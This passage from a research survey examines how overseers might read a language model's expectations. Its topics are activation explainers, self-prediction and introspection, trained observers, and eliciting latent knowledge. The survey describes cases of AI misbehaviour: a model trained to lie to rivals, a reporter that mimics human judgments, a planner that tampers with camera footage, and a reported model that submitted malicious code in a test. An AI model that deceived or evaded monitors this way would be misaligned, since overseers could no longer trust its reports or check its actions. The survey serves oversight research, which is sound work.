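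Natural language autoencoders don't need questions. One network describes an activation in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined four of these systems released by Anthropic. Another language model, given only the description, could pick the true next 32 tokens out of ten options 97–99% of the time. But the preceding text contradicted or did not support more than 75% of the claims in the descriptions.

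The two results are compatible because a false detail can still help the reconstruction. A wrong surname, for example, can indicate that the text is about someone's name. The 75% isn't an error rate for expectations, because a claim like "The user is about to complain" would count as unsupported if nothing in the text said so, even if it described the model's expectation correctly. But a reader needs another check, such as rollouts, to tell such a claim from an invention.

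### Asking the model

The easiest approach is to ask the model whether the user will object. The answer is a new prediction, made after reading the question, and it may differ from what the model expected when it deleted the paragraph. Asking the model about its own future behaviour seems more promising, since it might have access to information about itself that nobody else has.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested how well models predict their own behaviour. They used nine sets of behavioural tests and nine models, three of which they also ran with reasoning switched on. In one set, a user pushes back against a correct answer, and the test measures how often the model gives way in each school or university subject. Blandfort and Pawar asked each model to predict its own rates, then correlated the predictions with the measured rates. A correlation of 1 would mean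 that the two patterns matched perfectly, and 0 that they didn't match at all.

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on itself, given its record in other situations | 0.19 |
| Another model, given the same record | 0.28 |
| The model on itself, given the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, given the exact items | 0.28 |
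| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact items | 0.35 |

Models predicted more accurately when they had more information, but they did about as well when asked about agents in general as when asked about themselves (the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is within the margin of error). Naming the model did bias the answers on harmful behaviours. Models gave rates for themselves that were 0.15 lower than for a generic agent when they had only a description, and 0.09 lower when they had the items. The largest models' self-reports were not detectably more accurate than those of smaller models.

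These results concern rates over many situations, which a model has no obvious way to inspect. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a single run of the network does not represent such a rate but may represent what the model is about to do in the current conversation. Asking the model whether it will restore the paragraph if this user complains could therefore work better than asking how often it gives in to complaints.

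An earlier result supports the narrower kind of self-knowledge. In 2024, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned models to predict their own behaviour, and the models predicted it better than other models with the same information. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel accept this as evidence that a model has access to something beyond the input, but note that it might succeed by simulating its own response, without observing any internal state.

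#### The dispute over introspection

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* tests for observation more directly. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added a vector for a concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply. The model normally called the word an accident, but accepted it as intended if Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into its earlier activations. This suggests that the model uses those activations to judge whether it meant to say the word. Lindsey calls these abilities "highly unreliable".

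Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel object that a model could pass the injection test by noticing that something is unusual, without recognizing that anyone has altered its activations. They added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported these as injections, even when told to distinguish the two. They could not test the Claude models this way, so the result casts doubt on Lindsey's interpretation but does not directly refute it.

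They also require more of introspection than an overseer needs, because the model must represent the fact that it is in a certain state as well as being in it. An overseer who wants to learn whether a model expects an objection only needs the model's answer to be accurate and to change whenever the expectation changes. A success rate of 20% under ideal conditions is still well short of that standard.

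### Training a model to be readable

Ordinary training does little to reward a model for describing itself accurately. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) adds this incentive by training the open model Qwen3.6-27B in a separate "observer" role. The observer answers questions about the assistant, including what it will do next and how its behaviour would change if the prompt were different. Because the observer and the assistant are the same network, the observer can draw on the computation behind the assistant's replies. The correct answers come from sampling the assistant. In one part of the training, the observer states a probability and receives a penalty equal to the squared difference from the sampled rate. The expected penalty is lowest when the stated probability matches the one that sampling would give.

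The observer averaged an AUROC of 0.907 on five kinds of test outside its training, such as detecting lies and sycophancy. An activation oracle scored 0.796, and asking the assistant directly scored 0.776. Two larger models trained on the same questions and answers scored 0.684 and 0.647, which suggests that access to the assistant's computation matters. These tests covered what the assistant had already done, so they don't measure how well the observer forecasts.

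Training the observer also changed the assistant. Asking the assistant directly now scored 0.892, possibly because the skill carried over from one role to the other. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on the models' own records, the models learned to predict their earlier behaviour, but the training also changed how they behaved. The observer's training limits such changes by repeatedly pulling the assistant back towards its original outputs, and the observer did almost as well on the new assistant as on the old one (0.899). *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* nevertheless advises against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, since this could teach the assistant to evade the observer.

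#### Making the state predict the future

Another option is to train the internal state itself, with no questions or answers in words. Venkatraman, Rhinehart and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive-State Decoders*, did this for recurrent networks. They attached a simple linear decoder F to the network's internal state hₜ and added a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = task loss + λ Σₜ ‖F(hₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁, xₜ₊₂, …)‖²

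Here φ is a chosen summary of the next few observations, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The observations come from the recorded data, so nobody has to label hidden states. Each record contains only one of the possible futures, but as with the probe, predicting the average of φ over those futures gives the smallest squared error. If φ is 1 when the user objects in their next message and 0 otherwise, F(hₜ) becomes a probability of objection.

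The formula is the same as for training a predictive probe, but unlike a probe, this penalty also changes the network, so that the information has to be in the state. Venkatraman and colleagues aimed to improve performance rather than readability, and performance did improve in forecasting, imitating an expert and learning from rewards, though some values of λ made results worse. In their experiments, φ was usually the next two to ten observations themselves, which gives the average of each observation but not the probability of a particular sequence.

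That leaves the question of which summaries would capture the whole predictive state. Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi prove that random ones will do. Their summaries have the form

φᵢ = cos(Ωᵢ · x + αᵢ)

where x lists the numbers in a block of future observations, and Ωᵢ and αᵢ are drawn at random and then kept fixed. If the predictive state has p dimensions, the expected values of 2p + 1 such summaries almost surely identify it. For a state with three dimensions, seven are enough. The proof requires the set of possible states to have a fairly regular shape, and different states to give different probabilities for the chosen block. Because the summaries stay fixed, they also provide common coordinates for comparing two models, or two training runs of the same model.

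Seven averages of cosines may identify the state, and so determine the probability that a user objects, but computing that probability from them could take a complicated nonlinear function. If we know in advance which event we want to predict, it is simpler to make that event one of the summaries. Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi worked with numerical data, including recordings from the worm *C. elegans*, rather than text.

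*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) supports building readability into the model. It found that networks can pass the reconstruction test used for natural language autoencoders by describing only the gist of a text, or by using a private code that people would misread. Training the target model to make chosen content decodable worked better. In a small artificial setting, it raised the share of that content a probe could recover from 37% to 100%.

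As with a probe, the decoder may read information that the model doesn't use in its decisions. To check, a researcher could edit the state until the decoder's output indicates that an objection is nearly certain, then see whether the assistant leaves the paragraph in.

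## What does a model expect to follow from its own actions?

The usual outcome of an action in text can differ from what would happen if a model took the action itself. For example, people usually check that they don't need a directory before they delete it, so in most transcripts of deletions nothing bad follows. A model trained on such transcripts may expect a deletion to go well, which is correct as a prediction about transcripts. But if the model deletes a directory without checking, it has no grounds for the same confidence.

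### Reading about an action and taking it

Suppose a hospital's records show which patients got a drug and which recovered, but not how ill anyone was. Half the patients are severe cases. The doctors can tell which ones, and they give the drug to 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones. The table shows the share of patients who recover.

| | Severe cases | Mild cases | In the records | If someone assigns the treatment |
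|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the drug | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Without the drug | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.55 |

Nine in ten treated patients are severe cases, so their recovery rate in the records is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.54. Only one in ten untreated patients is a severe case, so their rate is 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.75. The last column is for someone who assigns the treatment without knowing how ill the patient is, so half of each group are severe cases. The drug helps both severe and mild cases, but it looks harmful in the records because the doctors mostly give it to patients who were less likely to recover with or without it.

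Written out, with s for severity, the two rates for the drug are

P(recovery | drug) = Σₛ P(recovery | s, drug) P(s | drug)

P(recovery | do(drug)) = Σₛ P(recovery | s, drug) P(s)

where "do" marks an action that someone imposes whatever the value of s. Only the weights differ. The first formula uses the mix of patients who get the drug in the records, and the second uses the mix among all patients.

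A model trained to continue these records would learn 0.54 and 0.75, which are the right predictions for continuing them. Suppose the same model then starts prescribing. It can't see severity either, so its own prescription gives no information about the patient, and the right predictions are now 0.70 and 0.55. If it keeps using 0.54 and 0.75, it will withhold a drug that helps everyone.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, use "self-delusion" for the mistake a model makes when it treats its own action as evidence about the world. In their example, one box holds a prize and another holds a frog. A model learns from an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. When the model has to choose without knowing, it picks a box at random. If it then conditions on its choice as it would on the expert's, it predicts the prize with certainty,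 whichever box it picked, although the correct probability is 1/2.

The error can persist after the outcome is known. Suppose the model gives a patient the drug and the patient recovers. Someone reading about this in the records should put the probability that the case was severe at 0.45/0.54, or 83%. A model that chose the drug without knowing the severity should put it at 0.25/0.70, or 36%. If the model uses 83% instead, it will start the patient's next course of treatment overestimating how ill the patient is likely to be.

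Specifying a good outcome and having the model generate the actions that lead to it doesn't help, though this is one way to get useful behaviour from a sequence model. In these records, 42% of the patients who recover had the drug, so a model conditioned on recovery would withhold the drug 58% of the time. This is because recovery suggests a mild case, and the doctors seldom treat mild cases. Ortega and colleagues point out that choosing a goal is itself an action, so conditioning on the goal creates false evidence in the same way.

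These problems disappear if the severity is in the text. When the record states that a case is severe, the recovery rate with the drug is 0.5 whether the model reads about the prescription or writes it. Ortega and colleagues note that observations are often rich enough to identify the situation, which limits the damage. A long context may provide enough information for a language model to do so. The danger is greatest when people acted on something they never wrote down, such as having checked the directory.

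### What each description needs

A belief state can give either pair of numbers, depending on how the model updates it. If the model treats the prescription as one more token from an HMM, the belief moves from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.1), because severe cases lead to a prescription with probability 0.9 and mild ones with probability 0.1. The prediction is then 0.54. The POMDP update instead takes the action as given, so the belief stays at (0.5, 0.5) until the outcome arrives, and the prediction is 0.70.

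To get the second pair from a belief, the model needs the belief as it stood before its own action, the recovery rates for each kind of patient, and the knowledge that severity came before treatment. In a hypothetical second hospital, a random half of patients get the drug, and severity comes afterwards as an effect of the drug. There, 90% of treated patients become severe cases, compared with 10% of untreated ones. Recovery depends on severity and treatment as before. Every combination of severity, treatment and outcome is as common as in the first hospital, but anyone who assigns the drug in the second will see a recovery rate of 0.54. Ortega and colleagues make the same point with the boxes, where the model would be right to expect the prize if choosing a box determined where the prize was.

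Whether a predictive state can distinguish the two hospitals depends on what its tests are. If they are stretches of text, it can't, because every stretch of text has the same probability in both hospitals. "Drug, then recovery", for example, has probability 0.27 in both. A predictive state made of such tests therefore can't determine what would happen if the model assigned the drug, however many tests it includes. The action tests described earlier do distinguish the hospitals, since "recovery, if given the drug" has probability 0.70 in the first and 0.54 in the second.

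A model can learn that probability without any notion of severity, but it needs suitable data, such as records of a trial that assigned the drug by coin flip or the results of the model's own prescriptions. When the model prescribes, its choice depends only on its context and random sampling, so no hidden fact about the patient can affect both the choice and the outcome. Training on the results of a model's own actions therefore provides evidence that text by other people may lack. Ortega and colleagues show that the form of training matters even in ordinary supervised learning, where factual error signals teach a system to condition on an action and counterfactual ones teach it to treat the action as an intervention.

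This complicates the advice to hold an agent's actions fixed when sampling rollouts. If an investigator writes "drug" into the text and has a pure text predictor continue, the share of recoveries will be 0.54. To get 0.70, the investigator can have the model write the severity before the text mentions any treatment, then insert the drug, sample the outcome, and average over many runs. This works only if the model has seen records that mention severity. A post-trained model may already treat its own actions differently from those it reads about, since it responds differently to its own text in other ways. Comparing the two kinds of rollout could test this.

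### Reading consequences off an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the claim that an agent that acts well knows what its actions do. It shows that an investigator can work out the effects of such an agent's actions from its choices, without looking at its activations.

The proof assumes an environment with finitely many states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and the transition probabilities never change. The agent sees the full state and chooses its actions deterministically. Its goals can be sequences of sub-goals to achieve in order, and the number of sub-goals is the goal's depth. The proof also assumes the agent is competent, meaning that for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. For example, an agent with δ = 0.1 succeeds at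 least 90% as often as an optimal one.

Suppose pulling a lever opens a hatch with probability 0.7, and the investigator wants to recover that number. The investigator gives the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- step left first, then pull the lever ten times and have the hatch open at most k times
- step right first, then pull the lever ten times and have the hatch open more than k times

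The agent's first step shows which it considers more likely. With k = 6, the chance of at most six openings is 0.35, so a perfect agent steps right. With k = 7, the chance of at most seven is 0.62, so it steps left. The switch from right to left shows that the hatch opens about seven times in ten. An imperfect agent may choose wrongly when the two options are nearly equal, but a bad choice between very unequal options would cost it too much success. For an action that leads to a given state with probability p, the error of the estimate p̂ is therefore limited:

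|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For the lever, with δ = 0.1, this bound is 0.10 at depth 50 and 0.03 at depth 500. Even with δ = 0.9, it is 0.09 at depth 500. For rare events, the bound can be larger than the probability itself. If an action has a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying something, the bound at depth 500 with δ = 0.1 is about two in a thousand, so the estimated probability could be zero. Competence on such goals therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent has learned about rare disasters.

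The result also requires goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes may reveal nothing about these probabilities, even if it pursues them perfectly.

The method was tested on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the bound gave no guarantee about the recovered probabilities. They were still close to the true ones on average, and they improved as the agents became able to handle deeper goals. The theorem may therefore be more useful in practice than its assumptions suggest, though the environment was small and the agents could observe all of it.

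Richens and colleagues stress that the proof shows the policy encodes a model of the environment, not that the agent uses one to plan. The estimates describe the real environment rather than the agent's beliefs about it, because the assumption is about the agent's actual success. If we instead assume that the agent chooses well according to its own model, the same method recovers that model. This is closer to what an overseer wants, but it assumes that the agent has such a model.

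#### When the agent can't see the state

The theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state, so it doesn't cover cases like the hospital, where a hidden fact causes the problem. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops this assumption and also allows the agent to choose at random.

δ must be below 1/2 to rule out agents that choose at random. If the agent keeps pulling the lever, exactly one of the two ways of reaching the goal works. An agent that picks between them by flipping a coin therefore succeeds half the time, whatever the lever does. If half the best possible success rate counted as competent, this agent would qualify, even though its choices reveal nothing about the lever.

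Cifuentes also found a way to ask fewer questions of agents that choose deterministically. The lever fails with probability 0.3. A perfect agent would prefer to aim for one failure over four successes in a row (0.30 against 0.24), but for three successes in a row over one failure (0.34 against 0.30). From these two choices alone, we can infer that the probability of failure is between 0.276 and 0.318.

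Surprisingly, the extension to hidden states holds even if all the states look the same to the agent. This is because the goals still refer to the true states. An agent that wanders at random will eventually reach the lever and pull it, and will repeat this as often as the goal requires, without knowing that it has done so. Its only real decision is the first step, for which it needs to know the odds. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if the agent also had to be quick, since wandering would no longer be the best strategy.

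Goals about what an agent will observe are more natural, but what can be recovered from an agent with such goals is an open problem, which Cifuentes leaves to future work. If every state looks the same, any policy does equally well at these goals, so the agent's choices can't reveal how the states change. Only the belief-state description needs that missing information. When all observations are identical, every action test has probability 0 or 1, so there is nothing left to learn about the predictive state. It seems plausible that competence at goals about observations would reveal the probabilities of action tests but leave the hidden states undetermined, though this is a conjecture.

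### Information that does not decide the action

These theorems assume that the agent behaves competently. Current agents often choose badly, and it is useful to know whether they do so because they lack the relevant information or despite having it.

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The model had to move through a small maze, pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. It saw the whole maze as text before each move, reasoned in writing and then chose one of four directions. The study covers 3,194 of these decisions.

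The researchers trained probes to read the agent's location, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. Together these give a decoded belief about the state. To estimate the agent's preferences, they looked for a value g for each state that would best explain its choices, assuming that it tends to move to states with higher values. The belief-action gap is then

gap = maxₐ′ E[g(state after a′)] − E[g(state after a)]

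where a is the action the agent took, a′ ranges over all four actions and the average E is over the decoded belief. Suppose the probe gives one cell a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2. Going up leads to a state worth 1 from the first cell and 0 from the second, and going left leads to states worth 0.2 and 0.9. Going up is worth 0.8 on average and going left 0.34, so an agent that goes left has a gap of 0.46.

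The gap averaged 0.467 when the model had to answer without reasoning and 0.268 after it reasoned. The decoded location became less precise after reasoning, so the model doesn't seem to have chosen better by working out where it was. The probe identified the exact cell in 34.8% of new states before reasoning and 13.1% after. It came within one cell 95.5% of the time before and 60.8% after.

This doesn't mean that the model lost track of its position, because the later probe read only the last three tokens of the reasoning, and the model can still attend to the maze in the prompt. The size of the gap is also uncertain. The estimated values predicted 29.2% of new choices before reasoning and 45.2% after, where guessing would give 25%, so some of the gap may come from wrong estimates of what the agent prefers. The researchers also fitted the values separately for the two conditions, so the gaps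 of 0.467 and 0.268 may not be on quite the same scale.

#### When the choice settles

Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the reasoning at many points and made the model choose immediately. They define commitment as the point after which the model's preferred action no longer changes. The median commitment point was 49% of the way through the reasoning. In the 753 decisions where the text contained a clear statement of the choice, commitment almost always came before that statement, with a median lead of 523 tokens. Before committing, the model changed its preferred action six times on average. Much of the decision seems to form during the reasoning here, whereas in the tool-calling experiments described earlier, the decision to call a tool was often predictable before the reasoning started.

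Corrected beliefs explain few of these changes of mind. At various points in the reasoning, the researchers asked the model six questions about the current state, such as whether there was a wall to its left. Across 682 changes of preferred action, an answer switched between right and wrong only 14 times. The model may have been reconsidering where each move would lead, which these questions don't cover.

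To see what controls the choice, the researchers edited the activations of up to 12 tokens at the end of the partial reasoning. Adding a direction associated with a particular action produced that action 3.6% of the time, the same as a random direction of equal length. Replacing the activations of the whole window with those from another decision worked 20.8% of the time at the best layer. Adding one sentence of text that declared the model's second choice correct was far more effective. It switched the model's preference every time when the model gave its eventual action a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time when that probability was 0.95 or more. The model can still attend to all the reasoning before the edited tokens, so the weak effect of the activation edits doesn't show that it ignores the information in those activations. Okcu and colleagues draw the same limited conclusion.

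In three cases the model walked into a wall even though it correctly answered, when asked about that direction, that a wall was there. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reports a more serious example, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a July 2026 cybersecurity test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the test in simulation and found that the model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

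Answering a separate question is a new computation, so neither result establishes that the model expected the wall or the harm when it acted. Whether or not it did, an overseer can't assume that a model will act on its correct answer about an action's consequences.

#### Values that a probe can read

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, examined the activations of three open models as they chose actions, looking for expectations about those actions. They used two environments. In one, the agent crosses a five-by-five grid but sees only neighbouring cells. In the other, WebShop, it shops on a simulated website and gets a reward for buying a product that fits the request.

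The researchers trained linear probes to compare the values of the available actions. In the grid, an action's value depends on the shortest remaining route on the map the agent has seen so far. In WebShop, they made the agent click on a product, let it continue from there 40 times, and averaged the rewards. Because they carried out the click instead of looking for it in transcripts, this average measures what follows if the agent takes the action, as the second pair of numbers does in the hospital example.

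The probe often favoured the better action when the model chose a worse one. The table gives the share of decisions in each category, leaving out those where both the probe and the model were wrong.

| Environment and model | Both right | Only the probe right | Only the model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6% | 58.3% | 1.8% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2% | 37.5% | 0.1% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 64.0% | 34.2% | 0.2% |
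| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 40.4% | 43.9% | 8.3% |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5% | 39.8% | 12.7% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 40.4% | 39.8% | 9.5% |

Luo and colleagues call this value-policy dissociation and conclude that the models represent the values without reliably using them. However, the probes, unlike the models, were trained on the correct values, so they could be right where the model's own expectation was wrong, as could a probe trained on real users' objections. In the grid, simple distance to the goal can't explain the probe's success, because the probe also ranked actions correctly where the agent had to go around an obstacle. But another probe could read the agent's map of the grid very accurately, so the value probe may itself have computed some of the values from the map.

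Pushing the activations along the probe's direction had little effect on the choice. The researchers then collected pairs of cases that differed in value, such as a grid with a certain cell blocked or free. They learned to predict the difference in activations from the difference in value, which is the reverse of what a probe does. Adding the predicted change to the activations, a method they call Natural Value Transport, shifted the models' preferences more consistently, mainly in later layers.

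Emneby and colleagues found that a probe can rely on directions that barely vary, which suggests a reason. This reliance comes from dividing by variance. Predicting activations from values avoids that division, so the resulting edit resembles the changes that occur in the network when values differ.

Finally, the researchers used the probe to identify the better action and the edits to push the model towards it. In the grid, success rose from 14% to 30% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 58% to 64% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 59% to 68% for Qwen2.5-32B. With only 100 mazes, the smaller gains could be partly luck, and in the grid the system also replaced illegal moves with the legal move the probe rated highest. In WebShop, the average reward rose for all three models, most clearly for Qwen2.5-32B, from 0.358 to 0.452. These gains show that the activations contain enough information to improve the choice,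 but not whether the models had computed the values themselves, since the probe learned from the right answers which way to push. Luo and colleagues do establish that a direction that can be used to read a value may work poorly for changing the choice.

### Actions the model does not take

A network doesn't have to keep the probabilities of tests for actions it won't take. To choose between two commands, it may only need to encode which is better. The path-finding evidence described earlier suggested that small transformers encode correct routes they don't take. Sion tried to find out whether a large model does the same when it chooses, but ran into difficulties.

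Gemma-4-31B read a list of rules that formed a small maze and had to answer with the better of two opening moves, A and B. Sion tested whether a probe could identify, just before the model answered, the second place along the path it was about to reject. There were six candidates, and the probe had to be right in both of two related mazes. Sion fixed the test and the criteria for success in advance and ran it once, on 293 pairs of mazes. The probe was right on 2.0% of the pairs, slightly below the 2.8% expected from guessing. A simple baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's choice, but no activations, was right on 19.5%.

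This failure revealed little about the model, because the probe was too weak. It compared the activations with each place name's raw embedding, and it couldn't even identify places that the prompt linked directly to the chosen move. Sion replaced the raw embeddings with the activations at the points where the model reads each name. The new probe identified the place on the rejected path in about 69% of pairs.

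But only two places were two steps from the start, one on each path, so the probe could have worked by elimination. A decoder built to work by elimination did even better, at 81.8%.

The repaired test removes this shortcut. The rejected path now forks, with one branch leading to a reward and the other to a dead end. Paired mazes swap the two branches but keep the chosen path the same. The swapped rules come after both place names in the prompt, so the activations at those names are identical in both mazes. A decoder that uses only the names and the model's choice must therefore give the same answer for both mazes and get one wrong.

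The probe did not reliably beat chance on this test, with 52.1% right against 50%. It did much better on the chosen path, identifying which of twelve candidate places the move led to 88.6% of the time and how the path continued 75.6% of the time. So the probe was no longer generally too weak.

The result still doesn't show that the model represents nothing about the rejected path. Sion looked at only one position, the last before the answer, with one type of probe. The model may have worked out the alternative at an earlier position, or stored it in a form that this probe can't read, even though the probe works on the chosen path. When the swapped rules came before the place names, the probe was right 70.3% of the time, and decoders that used only the names and the choice did much worse. Some information about the rejected path was therefore available in that arrangement, but as with the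 path-finding results, this isn't evidence that the model compared the two paths. Sion could also have missed a small effect, and estimates that even a new test with 600 sets of mazes would have only about a 35% chance of detecting an advantage of two percentage points.

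## What can a model know that its predictions do not show?

If a thief takes a diamond and leaves a photograph of it in front of the security camera, the camera will still show a diamond. A model could predict the camera's images perfectly, and its predictions would look the same as if the diamond were safe. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) turned cases like this into a research problem.

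*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show if the system carries them out. The system searches for actions that lead to footage people approve of. People have to judge by the footage because many of the action sequences are too complicated for them to follow. The search may therefore find a plan that loses the diamond but makes the camera show it still in place.

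Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor must in some sense know about the tampering, because otherwise it couldn't have predicted what the camera would show. They want to add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions like "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting the reporter to answer from what the predictor knows.

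The natural way to train the reporter is on cases that people understand, using answers that they supply. But two kinds of reporter would give the same answers on these cases, and so have the same loss. A direct translator finds whatever in the predictor's computation corresponds to the diamond's location and puts it into words. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the actions and the footage, and answers with that. When a plan is too clever for people to follow, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is safe. If people sometimes label cases wrongly, training favours the simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

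Better labels don't fully solve this. Suppose a person operates the vault, tries to fool the onlookers, and supplies the labels. The operator might exploit one of a hundred software weaknesses, one that the onlookers didn't think to check. A reporter that simulates the onlookers would get the label wrong. A reporter that simulates someone who checks all hundred would get it right, but would still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows. Christiano and colleagues describe similar problems when AI assistants help the labellers. They reject any strategy for which they can describe a plausible failure, however unlikely. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a contest in early 2022 drew 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, but most entries explored approaches that the organizers had already considered.

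### Facts with and without a revealing test

The diamond's location is part of a hidden state, and the question is whether any test depends on it. It is easy to construct a hidden fact that no test depends on. For example, in the Zero-One-Random process, we can split SR, the state that emits the random bit, into a red copy and a blue copy. When the process leaves S1, it enters either copy with equal probability. Both copies emit 0 or 1 with equal probability and then lead to S0, so every test has the same probability from red as from blue. The predictive state therefore leaves out the colour, and a network can't improve its predictions by tracking it.

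In this version nobody could know the colour, because the history contains no information about it. In the earlier process, which begins with an A or a B and then behaves the same way after either, the history does reveal the hidden fact. A probe could read the letter at the position where it appears. But next-token training does not reward the network for carrying the letter forward, so a belief probe at later positions may also find nothing.

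Tampering with the vault is different, because someone could go in and look. The table gives the probabilities of two tests for three hidden states.

| Hidden state | Camera shows a diamond | Someone opens the vault and finds the diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond there, camera working | 1 | 1 |
| Diamond gone, photograph over the lens | 1 | 0 |
| Diamond gone, camera working | 0 | 0 |

If the belief is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the camera test has probability 0.9 and the inspection 0.6. The difference, 0.3, is the probability of tampering. The two tests together determine the whole belief, but the camera test alone does not, since it would also have probability 0.9 if the diamond were certainly gone and the photograph were 90% likely to be in place.

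A full predictive state for the vault therefore contains the fact that matters, but a trained predictor may not. If nobody ever enters the vault in the training footage, the predictor has to represent the photograph, because its predictions depend on it. It has less need to represent what is behind the photograph, because the diamond's location affects later footage only if the photograph might fall off. Otherwise the location makes no difference to predictions, like the colour of SR. So the argument that the predictor must know about the tampering is stronger for the state of the camera than for the location of the diamond. But knowing that the footage is false would be enough to reject the plan.

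### Predicting reports about the world

Language models predict text rather than camera images, but they have a similar limitation. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger and colleagues treat the whole process that turns events into training data as the model's "camera". That process includes writing things down, publishing them online, and collecting and filtering the results.

Suppose a pure text predictor is given "The guard opened the vault and found". The probability it gives to "the diamond" is the probability that a document would continue this way, which depends on whether the diamond is there and also on who writes about vaults and what they know. Hubinger and colleagues point out that we can condition such a model on an observation, such as a news report that the diamond is safe, but not on the fact that it is safe. A good predictor would account for every situation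 that could have produced the report, including one in which the reporter was fooled. The same applies to a written account of an inspection, so conditioning on one is not equivalent to inspecting the vault.

Hubinger and colleagues agree that using a predictive model to choose plans directly would probably require some access to its latent knowledge. But they argue that people could use it in other ways, such as predicting what human researchers would write after long work on a problem. The text itself is then what people want, so it matters less that the model predicts only text. More ambitious requests are riskier because they describe less likely situations, and the model may predict that something other than careful researchers, such as a malicious AI system, produced the text. All this assumes that the model is purely a predictor, which Hubinger and colleagues consider uncertain for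 models trained further on human feedback.

### Can a belief probe find the fact?

A probe for tampering would read the hidden state directly, so nobody would have to think of an inspection that would reveal the tampering. But the probe needs labels, and people can supply reliable ones only for cases they understand. In those cases, "the diamond is there" and "a person would say the diamond is there" get the same label, so the probe could learn either one, just as the reporter could.

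Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows that a probe trained on one kind of conversation can give reversed results on another. In a simple game, the prompt gives the model a secret bit to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time, then trained a linear probe for the secret bit using only conversations with allies. On conversations with rivals, the probe's AUROC was 0.006, which means it ranked them almost perfectly backwards.

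With an ally, the true bit and the answer the game calls for are the same, so the labels can't determine which one the probe reads. With a rival they are opposites, which is why the same probe scores 0.994 as a detector of the answer the game calls for. When Jayabahu added rival conversations labelled with the true bit, a new probe scored 1.000, so the true bit was already decodable.

Testing a probe on more of the easy cases may not reveal the problem. In another experiment, the system prompt told Llama-3.1-8B to deceive rivals. Jayabahu trained two probes on conversations with allies, each with a different wording of this prompt. Both probes scored perfectly on new conversations with allies, but on the same set of conversations with rivals, one scored 0.986 and the other 0.080.

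The successful probe had two advantages that a probe for tampering would lack. The prompt stated the secret bit, so the probe may have read a leftover copy of it. More importantly, Jayabahu knew the right labels for the lies, which nobody can supply for tampering that people don't understand.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a general result about this problem for models trained to answer questions. They define an honest answer as the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. If an evaluator rewards answers that match its own best guess, and makes mistakes during training that the model can learn, then every model that performs optimally will give the evaluator's guess rather than the honest answer. If the evaluator would make mistakes only outside training, training may still produce such a model, provided it does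 not favor some models over others that perform equally well.

The second result shows that this can happen but not that it is likely. It also covers only training that depends on a model's behaviour, so it doesn't rule out methods that use the model's activations. The proof assumes that the model and the people share variables, such as one for "diamond". Christiano and colleagues consider a mismatch here one of the hardest parts of ELK, because the best predictor might work with atoms and have no unit that corresponds to a diamond.

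#### How well truth probes transfer

Early experiments gave some reason for optimism. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns and colleagues, 2022) used no labels. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes it as finding directions in a model's activations that recover information about truth. In 2023, Mallen and colleagues trained "quirky" models that made systematic errors when, for example, the name Bob appeared in the prompt. Probes on the middle layers often recovered the correct knowledge whatever the model answered, according to the summary in *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026).

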